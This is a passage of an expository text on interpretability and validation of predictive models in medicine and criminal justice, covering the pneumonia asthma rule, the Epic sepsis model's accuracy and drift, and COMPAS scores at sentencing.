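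The new model also had the asthma pattern, as a term that lowered the predicted risk. An expert can set that term to zero or redraw it so that asthma raises the risk, without retraining the model. Setting it to zero makes asthma neutral, which still understates the risk if asthma patients are in greater danger at home. Redrawing it requires knowing how much asthma raises the risk, which can't be determined from the records. Some of the pattern may also remain in other terms, since the inputs include wheezing and chronic lung disease.

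Chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain also lowered the predicted risk, and the researchers suspected that these patients, too, had received earlier or more aggressive care. They left this for further investigation and warned against reading any of the curves as cause and effect. The curve for heart rate also revealed that the records had no values between 40 and 120, because the database had coded normal heart rates as zero.

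### Rudin's argument for readable models

In *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, Rudin (2018) argues that developers should use models that people can read directly, instead of explaining opaque ones afterwards. She expects post-hoc explanations to perpetuate bad practice in fields such as healthcare and criminal justice. One reason to take this seriously is that an explanation that sometimes differs from the model, like the bank's extracted rule, misleads some people who have no way of knowing it. If an explanation always matched the model, it could replace the model.

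Defenders of opaque models usually reply that these models are more accurate, and that in medicine accuracy saves lives. *Predicting dire outcomes of patients with community acquired pneumonia* (Cooper, 2005), a later study from the same project, concludes that it is important to seek the highest possible predictive performance. *The Secrets of Machine Learning* (2019) questions whether a high-stakes decision ever needs an opaque model, and complains that most people who use machine learning never try to build a readable one. The results for the GA²M support that doubt, at least for tabular data.

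An opaque model's extra accuracy is in predicting the label, and in the Pittsburgh asthma case the label was wrong for the purpose. A network that captured the effects of past treatment more precisely would have scored higher on the test and been more dangerous in the emergency department. Caruana (2017) concluded in a talk that even a model with an AUC of 0.95, trained on a million patients, is not safe to use until a human expert can understand and edit it.

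This seems right but incomplete, because a model can be readable in principle and still be too long to read. The Pittsburgh rule sets contained 204 rules on average, and a weighted vote decided when rules conflicted. *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models* (Slack, Friedler and colleagues, 2019) reports an experiment with 1,000 people, who became less accurate at working out a model's output as the number of operations increased. The readmission model had over 4,000 terms, and Caruana's team did not try to examine the whole model but showed the six most important terms for each of three patients.

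There is also the matter of who is reading. The asthma rule stood out because doctors already knew that asthma is dangerous for someone with pneumonia. The terms for chest pain and chronic lung disease are less obviously wrong, and nobody in the 1990s project recognised a problem with either, although it had readable models of the same patients. (Those models may not have shown the patterns as clearly.)

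### Faults that the reader does not expect

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, tested what happens when the reader of an explanation does not know what to look for. They trained neural networks to estimate bone age from hand X-rays, grade arthritis from knee X-rays and recognise dog breeds. In some of the training data, they added a misleading signal to the images of a single class: a hospital tag, a pattern of stripes or a blurred background.

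They counted a network as faulty only if it depended on the signal. To test this, they added the signal to images that the network had assigned to other classes. If more than 85% of the images switched to the class associated with the signal, they labeled the network faulty. If fewer than 10% switched for any signal, they labeled it normal. They then applied three kinds of explanation. Feature attribution maps the pixels that matter. TCAV, a concept method, measures how much an output depends on a concept that the user has chosen. The third kind lists the training images that most influenced an output.

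When the researchers knew about the tag and tested images that contained it, the attribution maps highlighted it. For bone age, the maps' similarity to an ideal map that marks only the tag was between 0.65 and 0.81, where 1 means identical. But maps from normal networks, which ignored the tag, scored 0.46 to 0.61, so an engineer could easily suspect a sound network of relying on the tag. Attribution and TCAV both performed poorly on the blurred background, even when the researchers knew about it.

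Adebayo and colleagues compared maps from faulty and normal networks on images without the tag, to imitate an engineer who doesn't know about it. For bone age, similarity was 0.35 to 0.39 for three attribution methods and 0.75 for the fourth. They conclude that the maps would not reveal the fault, although the three lower figures indicate only weak similarity on their own scale, so those maps did differ. But a map of an image without a tag cannot highlight the tag, and an engineer would not normally have a fault-free copy of the network to compare against.

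They also asked 200 people, about half of whom had trained a model before, whether they would recommend a dog-breed model for use, from 1 (definitely not) to 5 (definitely). Only some participants received a warning about possible misleading signals. The table gives the median ratings.

| Explanation | Normal, no warning | Normal, warning | Faulty, no warning | Faulty, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
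| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| SmoothGrad (attribution) | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV (concepts) | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

Only people who had both the warning and TCAV rejected the faulty model. Without the warning, explanations lowered its median rating from 4 to 3, so they may have raised some doubt, but a 3 would not stop a hospital from installing it. *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more optimistic. It proposes a way to compare how well different kinds of explanation detect unknown signals, and according to its full title, some may be effective. But even if an explanation contains the necessary information, someone has to notice it.

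This evidence concerns images and post-hoc explanations, so it doesn't count against Rudin's position. Unlike a blurred background, asthma was a labelled column in the list of inputs. In both cases, though, somebody has to suspect the right thing. The Pittsburgh doctors were in the same position as the participants who were warned, at least for asthma.

### Whether people notice mistakes in a model they can read

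*Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability* (Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues, 2018) tested readable models in four experiments with 3,800 people. Participants estimated the prices of New York apartments with help from a linear model that used either two inputs or eight. Some saw the model's weights and others saw only its predictions. The predictions were otherwise the same, so any difference in behaviour came from how the researchers presented the model.

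The model added $350,000 for each bathroom and did not account for the ratio of bathrooms to bedrooms, so its prediction was much too high for the last apartment in the test, an invented one with one bedroom and three bathrooms. People who could see the model's weights had enough information to find the reason, but in the first experiment, with 1,250 participants, they stayed closer to the prediction than people who couldn't see the weights. For a real apartment with one bedroom and two bathrooms, people who could see the weights made worse price estimates than those who couldn't, and people with no model did better than either group. A second experiment, with 750 new participants and prices cut to a tenth, gave very similar results.

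Seeing the weights of the two-input model helped people predict its output but did not make them more likely to follow it on ordinary apartments, where following it would have improved their estimates.

The later experiments suggest why people missed the mistake. In the third, participants wrote down their own estimates before seeing the model, and those who then saw the weights corrected its mistakes better than in the earlier experiments. In the fourth, some participants saw a note pointing out an apartment's unusual layout, and for them the disadvantage of seeing the weights almost disappeared. The researchers think the weights had distracted people from the apartment itself.

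The participants in the apartment study were members of the public doing a short online task for a few dollars, and doctors may well be more careful. They also had to catch a mistake in one case while making an estimate, whereas in Pittsburgh experts examined the rules before anyone used them on a patient. A hospital with an additive model would probably gain more from having specialists review its curves before approval than from displaying the curves beside every prediction. At the bedside, a short warning that a patient is unusual might help more than the curves.

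## The Epic sepsis model in hospitals

The Epic sepsis model is meant to warn hospital staff in time to treat sepsis, a severe reaction to infection in which organs begin to fail. Early treatment saves lives, but sepsis is hard to recognise while it is developing. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* cites an official estimate that one in three patients who die in hospital has sepsis. More than half of US hospitals use health-record software from Epic Systems, which supplies the model. Experts read the asthma rule before anyone used it on a patient, but the sepsis model was already running in hundreds of US hospitals by the time University of Michigan researchers published what they described as its first independent test.

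### From a score to an alert

Version 1 of the Epic sepsis model came out in 2018. Every 15 minutes, it calculates a score from 0 to 100 from each adult patient's record and alerts staff if the score reaches a threshold that the hospital sets. Michigan chose 6, within Epic's suggested range of 5 to 8 (Kamran, Tjandra and colleagues, 2024, *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*).

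The model is a penalised logistic regression. It gives every input x a fixed weight β and adds up the results:

ln(p / (1 − p)) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + … + βₖxₖ

Here p is the predicted risk. "Penalised" refers to the training, which looks for weights that fit the recorded outcomes but adds a penalty for large ones:

minimise: misfit to the outcomes + λ × total size of the weights

The penalty reduces how much the model fits chance patterns in the training data, and a larger λ strengthens the penalty. The list of weights is a complete global explanation.

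The Michigan researchers called the model proprietary, but Epic replied that its customers' administrators can see the full formula and all the inputs on their own systems. Fierce Healthcare quoted Epic's statement in *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*. So a hospital could have inspected the weights before switching on the alerts.

### The test at Michigan

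Wong, Otles and colleagues (2021), in *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, checked the scores from 38,455 hospital stays between December 2018 and October 2019. Sepsis occurred in 7% of them. The AUC was 0.63, while Epic's own documents gave 0.76 to 0.83. These are the counts at Michigan's threshold, worked out from the published figures:

| | Sepsis | No sepsis | Total |
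|---|---|---|---|
| Alert | 843 | 6,128 | 6,971 |
| No alert | 1,709 | 29,775 | 31,484 |
| Total | 2,552 | 35,903 | 38,455 |

The model flagged 33% of sepsis cases (its sensitivity). Of the patients it flagged, 12% developed sepsis (its positive predictive value), so staff had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model raised an alert in 18% of all hospital stays.

Many of those 843 patients were already receiving treatment. Only 183 had not received timely antibiotics, and an alert could have helped them most. They made up one in 38 of all the patients the model flagged.

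Epic objected that hospitals should tune the model before using it, and that a threshold of 6 suits a rapid response team that wants to flag more patients. A higher threshold would produce fewer false alarms, but it would miss more than the 67% of cases the model already missed. The AUC would stay at 0.63 because it doesn't depend on the threshold.

### Whether the score adds anything to a doctor's suspicion

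Karandeep Singh, one of the Michigan researchers, attributed the gap between the two AUCs to the outcome label. Epic had trained the model on cases that hospitals billed as sepsis, and had dated the onset of sepsis to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Billing practices vary between hospitals, and this kind of label leaves out cases that clinicians miss. Singh added that Epic's analysis wasn't wrong, given its definition of sepsis.

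Kamran and colleagues then measured how much the timing matters. They calculated the results for 77,582 stays at Michigan from 2018 to 2020 three times, each time using only the scores up to a different cut-off. The earliest cut-off was the first order for antibiotics, fluids, a blood culture or a lactate test, which they took as the first sign that a clinician suspected sepsis.

| Scores counted | AUC | Sensitivity | Positive predictive value |
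|---|---|---|---|
| Until discharge | 0.87 | 79% | 16% |
| Until the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 | 38% | 8% |
| Until the first sign of clinical suspicion | 0.47 | 20% | 5% |

Before clinicians acted, the score predicted sepsis no better than chance. In 85% of sepsis cases, they acted before the patient met the formal criteria, so an alert between those two points mostly gave them no new information. Kamran's team call this label leakage. They suspect it arose partly because the inputs included antibiotics. A doctor who suspects sepsis orders them, and the order raises the score.

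Part of the fall in AUC from 0.62 to 0.47 is due to having less data early in a stay. Records held a median of 22 orders at the first sign of suspicion and 79 when patients met the criteria. To allow for this, the researchers built a simple model from vital signs, nursing scores, demographics and past visits, without clinicians' orders. Its AUC also fell, from 0.60 to 0.51. This drop of 0.09 compares with 0.15 for the Epic model, so the Epic model's reliance on clinicians' behaviour probably explains some of its loss but not most of it.

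This is the only fault of the model that its weights could have revealed. An administrator who saw antibiotics in the list of inputs might well have asked whether a warning is useful after treatment has started. But the list could not have shown how often warnings came after treatment, because that depends on the order of events in thousands of patient records.

### Transfer to a new hospital and drift over time

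Epic developed version 1 on 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems between 2013 and 2015, as Wong and colleagues note in the Michigan validation. Michigan was not one of the three systems. In *All models are local*, Youssef, Pencina and colleagues (2023) treat the lower AUC outside those systems as evidence that a single fixed model doesn't suit every hospital.

The gap between Epic's AUC and Michigan's is weaker evidence than it appears that the model performs worse at a new hospital, because the two evaluations also differed in the years they covered, how they defined sepsis and which scores they counted. In Kamran's data, changing the cut-off for which scores counted moved the AUC by 0.25 at a single hospital, while the gap between Epic and Michigan is only 0.13 to 0.20. The differences in definitions alone might account for the whole gap. The Michigan test also cannot show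 drift, because it produced one figure for the whole period.

*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) comes close to a fair test of transfer, which compares several hospitals over roughly the same period with the same definition of sepsis. The researchers ran version 1 in the background at four health systems between 2023 and 2025, and its AUC ranged from 0.65 to 0.84. The weights were the same everywhere, so the difference must come from the patients and the way each hospital works. The model tends to perform worse at hospitals with more complex patients and higher sepsis rates.

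A test of drift would instead follow one hospital over the years. *Evaluation of domain generalization and adaptation on improving model robustness* describes such a comparison for a different sepsis model, trained on intensive care patients from 2008 to 2010. When the model was applied to patients from 2017 to 2019, it missed one more sepsis case and raised seven more false alarms per 100 patients, of whom 11 were expected to have sepsis. That is a modest loss for about nine years, and most of it is extra work for staff.

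### What COVID-19 did to the alerts

In *Quantification of Sepsis Model Alerts in 24 US Hospitals*, Wong, Cao and colleagues (2021) aligned records from 24 hospitals by the date of each hospital's first COVID-19 case. They counted the patients whose score reached 6, counting each patient at most once a day.

| Week beginning | Patients in hospital | Alerts per day | Share of patients |
|---|---|---|---|
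| 21 days before first case | 10,159 | 953 | 9% |
| Day of first case | 9,830 | 921 | 9% |
| 7 days after | 8,593 | 911 | 11% |
| 14 days after | 6,861 | 1,042 | 15% |
| 21 days after | 6,634 | 1,363 | 21% |
| 35 days after | 6,536 | 1,504 | 23% |

The share of patients with alerts rose partly because hospitals had fewer patients. They cancelled elective operations, so many of their healthiest patients stayed at home. If none of these patients would have triggered an alert, 953 alerts among the remaining 6,634 patients would come to 14%. The rest of the rise, from 14% to 21%, reflects 410 additional alerts a day, which must have come from sicker or different patients.

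At Michigan, nurses reported that the model was raising too many alerts. The hospital switched the alerts off in April 2020, three to four weeks after its first COVID-19 patient. Finlayson, Subbaswamy and colleagues (2021) describe the decision in *The Clinician and Dataset Shift in Artificial Intelligence*. They call the alerts spurious and write that the pandemic had fundamentally altered the relationship between fever and bacterial sepsis. Singh, a co-author, chaired the committee that made the decision. The hospital later went back to version 1 of the model, which triggered its alerts until the next version replaced it.

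The mix of patients changed, which is covariate shift and is well documented in the counts, but so did the probability that a patient with a fever had bacterial sepsis, which is concept drift. As an invented example, suppose that 15 of every 100 patients with a fever had bacterial sepsis before COVID-19. If 200 COVID-19 patients with a fever join those 100, and only 4 of the 200 have bacterial sepsis, the share falls to 19 in 300, or about 6%. A model with a COVID-19 test among its inputs could in principle tell the two groups apart, but version 1 had no such input because it predated the disease.

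The amount of concept drift is less certain than the letter suggests. The study of the 24 hospitals did not check whether the alerts were correct, and Kamran's team cite earlier work in which the model ranked patients about equally well with and without COVID-19. Its probabilities could still have been badly wrong, as in the invented outbreak at the clinic. The amount of drift also depends on the definition of sepsis, since a COVID-19 patient with failing organs who received antibiotics as a precaution might count as a case under one definition but not another. Even a correct alert could prompt the wrong response, because hospitals had built their sepsis procedures around bacterial infections, which respond to antibiotics.

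Inspecting the weights would not have revealed any of this, because they were the same in April as in February, just as the bank's rule stayed the same during its recession. If temperature was one of the inputs, a doctor who had the list of inputs and knew about the virus could have predicted more alerts, but not how many more. By then the nurses had already noticed the increase. A daily count of alerts and patients would also have shown it, without any outcome labels.

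### Epic's second version

In 2022, Epic released version 2, a gradient-boosted tree model with 66 inputs. It adds up the outputs of many small decision trees, so nobody can read it the way they could read the weights of version 1. Epic also changed the outcome label to Sepsis-3, a clinical definition that combines signs of organ failure with a suspected infection. Hospitals can now train the model on their own patients. In August 2025, 95 organisations with 731 hospitals were using version 2, and more than 100 organisations were still using version 1.

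The largest independent test is a 2026 study by Wong and colleagues, which covered 227,091 patient encounters. The researchers set the threshold at each site so that the model caught 60% of sepsis cases.

| | Michigan | Oregon | Emory | MetroHealth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AUC | 0.82 | 0.85 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Threshold | 14 | 29 | 37 | 35 |
| Share of flagged encounters with sepsis | 13% | 26% | 25% | 20% |
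| Alerts per case in the next 12 hours | 35 | 26 | 22 | 21 |

Version 2 did better than version 1 at all four sites and at every threshold. Its AUC was still between 0.80 and 0.90 when the researchers counted only the scores from before clinicians showed any sign that they suspected sepsis. But a hospital still can't copy another's settings. Michigan would catch fewer than 60% of its cases if it adopted MetroHealth's threshold of 35. The number of alerts also remains high. Michigan's nurses would spend almost six hours on alerts for every case found, assuming each alert takes ten minutes and repeats aren't silenced. Up to 30% of sepsis patients never got a usable warning, because they met the criteria within an hour of arrival, before a blood count was available.

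The comparison may favor version 2 because its alerts were live during the study, while version 1 ran silently. An alert may lead a doctor to order a culture and antibiotics, which are part of the definition of sepsis, so the alert itself can make the model's prediction appear correct. The researchers found no rise in the recorded sepsis rate after the switch, so this effect was probably small.

Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026), in *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, avoided this problem by hiding the scores from staff. They tested a locally trained version 2 on 198,494 encounters at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in and around Boston. With the same scores for the same patients, the AUC was 0.89 under Sepsis-3, 0.94 under the definition that the government uses to rate hospitals, and 0.85 under the one for public health statistics.

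Two details make the AUC of 0.89 less impressive. More than two-thirds of the encounters were emergency department visits that ended with the patient going home, and few of those patients had sepsis, so they were easy to rank low. Among patients admitted from the emergency department, the AUC was 0.75. It was also 0.75 when the researchers counted only scores from before the first order for a lactate test. Stopping at the first order for a culture or antibiotics made no difference, but Sepsis-3 sets the start of sepsis at one of those orders, so there were few scores left to remove. A patient whose sepsis is never treated cannot count as a case, so Singh's complaint that Epic's original label left out the cases clinicians missed still applies in part.

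The least favourable result comes from a preprint by Tuttle, Maas and colleagues (2026), *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, which tested version 2 without local training on 31,951 stays at the Tufts hospitals. Using the customary method of one score per stay, they got an AUC of 0.86, close to the 0.90 that Currey and Tarabichi (2025) had found in an emergency department. When they instead judged the score at every hour by whether sepsis followed within the next eight hours, the AUC fell to 0.62, with 24 false alerts for every true one. They also simulated a common remedy for too many alerts, which is to mute them for eight hours after each one. The AUC then fell to 0.53, perhaps because an early false alert suppressed a later true one.

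The usual method favours the model in one respect, because for a patient with sepsis it uses the highest score in the eight hours before onset and ignores any false alarms on earlier days. Tuttle's hourly method is also biased, since it starts two hours after admission and so leaves out the earliest warnings. Its results also depend on the choice of an eight-hour window. It is still the more relevant method for a nurse who has to answer each alert. None of these studies measured whether patients lived longer.

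### Validation or explanation

Ghassemi, Oakden-Rayner and Beam argued in 2021 that hospitals should rely on this kind of testing. Their paper, *The false hope of current approaches to explainable artificial intelligence in health care*, criticizes explanations of single decisions. Suppose a heat map marks the area of a chest X-ray that led a model to diagnose pneumonia. The map shows where the model found something but not what it found, so the doctor has to infer that. If the area looks plausible, the doctor will tend to assume that the model used it sensibly, which the map can't establish. Explanations may then increase trust in a model without making it safer. Doctors already accept drugs whose mechanism nobody fully understands, on the basis of careful trials. Ghassemi and her colleagues therefore recommend rigorous validation, inside and outside the hospital where a model was developed,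 and advise against making explanations a condition of use. They accept that explanations can help developers and auditors to examine a model as a whole.

The Epic model mostly supports them. Validation revealed that version 1 missed two-thirds of cases, and the weights would never have revealed that. The version that nobody can read performed better everywhere. (The new label and the local training may deserve as much of the credit as the trees.)

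One reply is that a validation is only as good as its outcome label. The readable pneumonia model exposed a pattern that held just as well in the test data, so ordinary validation would not have caught it. Epic had also validated version 1 before selling it and reported a respectable AUC, but the outcome label depended on the clinicians' own actions. Someone who saw antibiotics among the inputs would have known which further test to ask for. Explanations can be useful in this way even if they prove nothing by themselves.

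Rudin's argument for readable models also still stands, because Ghassemi and her co-authors mainly criticise explanations added to opaque ones. But readability didn't help much with version 1, because nobody reading it was asking the right question. It was about as readable as a model gets, at least for administrators, and hundreds of hospitals ran it for three years before the 2021 test came out.

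The most important practical objection to relying on a single validation is that it goes out of date. A validation completed at Michigan in October 2019 would have been sound, but it would not have shown how the model performed in April 2020. Youssef and colleagues agree that validation should come first but object to treating it as a one-time event. They argue that a good result at one hospital says little about other hospitals or later periods.

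### Recurrent local validation

Youssef's team propose recurring local validation, in which every hospital tests a model on its own patients before switching it on and keeps testing it afterward. The hospital first runs the model on past records. It then runs the model in silent mode, storing the scores without showing them to anyone, and compares them with what happened to the patients. If the results are poor, the hospital can retrain the model on the data from the silent phase. After the alerts go live, it repeats the comparison at intervals.

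From the evaluations above, it is fairly clear what a hospital should measure:

- the AUC and calibration, under a definition of sepsis chosen in advance;
- sensitivity and the number of alerts per true case, at the threshold in use;
- the same figures for scores from before clinicians acted;
- results by ward and patient group, since Dutta's team found an AUC of 0.90 in the emergency department and 0.76 in intensive care for sepsis within eight hours;
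- the daily number of alerts and patients, which needs no labels.

How often to do this is harder, and Youssef's team give no interval. Sepsis labels at least arrive quickly, within days or weeks, because software can derive them from the patient's record. The limit is the number of cases. If a model catches 60% of n cases, the 95% margin of error on that figure is roughly

± 1.96 × √(0.6 × 0.4 / n)

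Dutta's team checked for drift every week for 24 weeks and found none. Their nine hospitals had about 243 Sepsis-3 cases a week, which gives a margin of error of 6 percentage points. But the two smallest hospitals had only 102 cases between them over the 24 weeks. Together they would need about three months to collect 50 cases, and the margin of error would still be 14 points. Weekly results there would mostly reflect chance. Small hospitals would do better to watch alert counts daily, calculate accuracy once or twice a year, and pool their results with similar hospitals if they can.

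Scheduled reviews alone are not enough, because some changes have a known date and should prompt a review when they happen. Finlayson and colleagues list such events, including a new laboratory test, an update to the records software that redefines an input, a merger that brings in rural patients, and a change in what insurers pay for a diagnosis of sepsis. They want a committee to track these events and front-line staff to have an easy way to report odd behaviour by the model. Staff reporting worked at Michigan in April 2020 because the committee had the authority to turn the alerts off.

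Nobody in this debate estimates what all this costs, but Dutta's study gives some idea of the work. The team matched the model's inputs to their own records, trained it on about 250,000 past encounters, ran it silently for five and a half months, and checked 35 patient records by hand to make sure the software was applying the definitions correctly. A hospital group with its own data scientists can do this work. A rural hospital with two sepsis cases a week probably has no data scientist and would have to rely on its vendor or a larger neighbouring hospital. Patients also lose out during the silent phase if the model is good, since nobody acts on its warnings.

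The model is harder to test once its alerts are live, because they can prompt clinicians to order cultures and antibiotics, which affect the sepsis label used to test it. In 2026, Wong's team could not run both versions silently because the hospitals already relied on the alerts for patient care. A hospital can therefore test the model most cleanly before it turns the alerts on.

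## COMPAS scores at sentencing

In 2012, Wisconsin's Department of Corrections adopted the COMPAS risk scores to help its staff manage offenders. By 2013, judges were citing the scores when they sent people to prison. The judges were using the scores for a decision they weren't built for, unlike hospitals that used the Epic sepsis model for the purpose its developer sold it for. The COMPAS formula is a trade secret, so outsiders who wanted to explain it had to imitate it.

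### What COMPAS is for

COMPAS stands for Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions. *Machine Bias* (2016), a ProPublica investigation, reports that Tim Brennan, a statistics professor, and Dave Wells, who ran a corrections programme in Michigan, invented it. They founded Northpointe (now equivant) in 1989 and set out to build a risk score for the corrections industry.

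A COMPAS assessment draws on an interview and the person's criminal record. One part scores the person's risk of misconduct before trial, of any new crime and of violent crime, each from 1 to 10. The other part covers needs such as housing, work and drug treatment. The 137 questions include whether a parent ever went to jail and how many friends take drugs, but none is about race. Most of the questions concern needs and are not used in the risk scores, according to equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*.

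The scores rank people against a reference group, so an 8 does not mean an 80% chance of a new crime. According to the department's instructions, a young, unemployed person with an early first arrest and a history of failed supervision will score medium or high for risk of violence even with no violent offences. The department expects staff to disagree with the score in about 10% of cases.

According to the developer's practitioner guide, cited in the Wisconsin Supreme Court's *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis* (2016), COMPAS is meant to help corrections departments place offenders, manage them and plan their treatment. In its summary of the *Practitioner's Guide to COMPAS Core* (2019), equivant lists modules for pretrial services, jail, probation, prison, parole and community corrections, but none for sentencing.

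### How the scores reached judges

In 2012, a Wisconsin corrections official described the system as a "giant correctional pinball machine" in which staff could use the scores at every decision point. After a felony conviction, for example, the department attached the assessment to the presentence report, a confidential background report that the judge reads before sentencing.

In February 2013, Paul Zilly came up for sentencing in Barron County for stealing a push lawnmower and some tools. The prosecutor had recommended a year in the county jail followed by supervision, and the defence had agreed to a plea deal. But COMPAS rated Zilly a high risk for violence. Judge James Babler called the assessment "about as bad as it could be", rejected the deal and imposed two years in state prison. On appeal, Brennan testified that he had not designed COMPAS for sentencing, although he had gradually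 softened on its use in courts. Babler cut the prison term by six months, to the 18 months he said he would probably have given without COMPAS.

Eric Loomis's case went to the Wisconsin Supreme Court. Prosecutors said he had driven the car in a drive-by shooting, which he denied, and he pleaded guilty only to fleeing an officer and driving a car without its owner's consent. He scored high on all three COMPAS risk scales. His presentence report stated that the scores should not be used to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe a sentence should be, but the prosecutor asked the judge to use them. Judge Scott Horne cited the scores, along with the seriousness of the crime and Loomis's record, when he ruled out probation and imposed six years of confinement and five of supervision.

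### The warnings that the court required

Loomis argued that the use of a secret formula had denied him due process because he could not check its accuracy. The Wisconsin Supreme Court rejected this argument in July 2016. It reasoned that he could check the 21 questions and answers in his report and dispute the resulting scores, and that Judge Horne had said he would have imposed the same sentence without the scores.

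The ruling allows judges to consider the scores when they divert low-risk people from prison, judge whether somebody can live safely in the community under supervision, or set the conditions of that supervision. It forbids them to use the scores to decide whether to imprison someone or how severe the sentence should be. Nor may a score be the deciding factor on community supervision. Every presentence report with COMPAS scores must carry these warnings:

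- The developer has kept secret how it weighs the factors and calculates the scores.
- The scores can identify groups of high-risk offenders, but not a particular high-risk individual.
- Some studies have questioned whether the scores disproportionately classify minority offenders as higher risk.
- The scores compare people with a national sample, and nobody has completed a validation for Wisconsin. Such tools need constant monitoring and re-norming as populations change.
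- The developer intended COMPAS for decisions by the Department of Corrections on treatment, supervision and parole, and did not develop it for sentencing.

The line between permitted and forbidden uses is hard to apply, because a judge who decides that someone cannot be supervised safely in the community has more or less decided to send that person to prison. Two justices wrote separately in *State v. Eric L. Loomis* to tighten the rule. Roggensack stressed that judges may consider COMPAS but may not rely on it, a distinction that is hard to check from outside. Abrahamson wanted judges to set out their reasoning about the tool on the record, which would give an appeal court something to review. The developer, equivant, took the ruling as good news and announced in *Wisconsin vs. Loomis* that the state could continue to use COMPAS to aid judges with sentencing.

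### Which part of the intended use changed

The decision changed most clearly of the four parts of intended use. The score was supposed to help staff choose how to carry out a sentence, but judges used it to choose the sentence. The population hardly changed, since the department would have assessed most of these people anyway. The lack of a Wisconsin validation was a gap, but it affected probation officers as much as judges.

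Using COMPAS scores at sentencing changed their purpose as well as the decision they informed. The Wisconsin Supreme Court lists four aims of sentencing: deterrence, rehabilitation, retribution and keeping dangerous people away from the public. A prediction of reoffending has no bearing on how much punishment somebody deserves. Mark Boessenecker, a California judge who trains colleagues to use risk scores, told ProPublica that a man who had molested a child every day for a year could be rated low risk because he had a job, while a drunk, homeless man would look high risk.

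A high score can also have opposite consequences depending on where it is used. Edward Latessa, who wrote a risk tool that competes with COMPAS, explained that a judge can take a high score to mean that a person on probation will need a lot of services. A probation office can treat the score as a reason to offer drug treatment, whereas Horne used it in court as a reason to rule out probation.

A readable formula might have helped here, more than it would with drift. The formula in the guide gives younger people higher scores, while many judges treat youth as a reason for leniency. A judge who saw that might well have questioned whether to use the score in sentencing. But Horne cited the scores even though the report in front of him contained a written warning.

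Measuring the scores' effect on sentences would be more informative than either. Wisconsin stopped putting the scores in presentence reports while the *Loomis* case was pending. Researchers could compare sentences from those months with sentences for similar crimes just before, although other things may also have changed.

### Imitating a secret formula

ProPublica obtained COMPAS scores for over 7,000 people arrested in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 or 2014, and checked who faced new charges within two years. Among those who did not reoffend, COMPAS had rated 44.9% of Black defendants and 23.5% of white defendants as higher risk. Among those who did reoffend, it had rated 28.0% of Black defendants and 47.7% of white defendants as lower risk. These percentages are calculated from scores and outcomes alone, so they are valid whatever formula COMPAS uses.

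ProPublica also wanted to know whether age or criminal history could account for the difference, and for that it needed a model of the scores. Larson, Mattu and colleagues (2016), in *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm*, describe the newsroom's methods. Their logistic regression had roughly this form:

ln(odds of a higher-risk score) = β₀ + β₁ × Black + β₂ × age + β₃ × prior crimes + β₄ × sex + β₅ × reoffended later

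ProPublica's model is a surrogate model because it imitates COMPAS outputs. Its inputs include race, which is not on the COMPAS questionnaire, and later reoffending, which nobody knew when COMPAS produced the scores. ProPublica reported that Black defendants were 45% more likely than otherwise similar white defendants to get a higher score for general reoffending, and 77% more likely to get a higher score for violent reoffending.

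The trouble is that β₁ absorbs whatever the other terms get wrong. Suppose that a secret score depends on age alone and gives a 9 to everyone aged 20, a 4 to everyone aged 30 and a 3 to everyone aged 40. One group has 60 people aged 20, 20 aged 30 and 20 aged 40. The other has 20, 60 and 20. The average scores are 6.8 and 4.8. A regression that draws a straight line through age explains about 1.3 points of that gap and attributes the other 0.7 to group membership, although the score ignores it. (All these figures are invented.)

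Rudin, Wang and Coker (2018), in *The age of secrecy and unfairness in recidivism prediction*, argue that something like this happened in Broward County, where Black defendants were younger on average. They write that ProPublica assumed a straight-line relation between age and score. (Larson and colleagues actually sorted people into three age bands, but a similar objection applies, since the score can change a lot within a band.)

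To find the true shape, Rudin's team started from the formula for the violence score in the practitioner guide, where each w is an undisclosed weight:

violence score = −w₁ × age − w₂ × age at first arrest + w₃ × history of violence + w₄ × education and work + w₅ × history of noncompliance

Somebody with no record before the current arrest should have the lowest possible score for their age. If the formula were right, the lowest scores would fall on a straight line when plotted against age, but they didn't. Each extra year of age lowered the violence score by about 0.205 points for people under 22, but by only 0.025 points for people over 48.

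The researchers took this curved lower edge to be the age term and subtracted it from the scores. They then trained several kinds of model to predict the remainder from criminal history, with and without race. For the general score, the best model's typical error was 0.520 points without race and 0.506 with it. They concluded that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history.

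"Weak" may slightly understate the link to race. If race split the defendants into two equal groups with otherwise similar records, an improvement of that size would correspond to an average gap of about 0.24 points. Among people in their twenties, a four-year age difference changes the general score by about the same amount. But the gap could also reflect answers the researchers did not have. They had none of the 22 items on work, education and drug use, and could not verify their assumption that the people on the lower edge had the least risky answers to those questions. Neither analysis can establish whether COMPAS would score two otherwise identical defendants of different races differently.

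Northpointe researchers Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza replied for the company. *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring* (Rudin, Wang and Coker, 2020) quotes them as saying that the equation was a "clearly informal description" for practitioners, in a guide that did not cover transformations of the variables. Rudin's team reasonably answered that an equation doesn't look informal. Northpointe's reply suggests that the age term is nonlinear, as Rudin's team had said, and that the published formula was incomplete.

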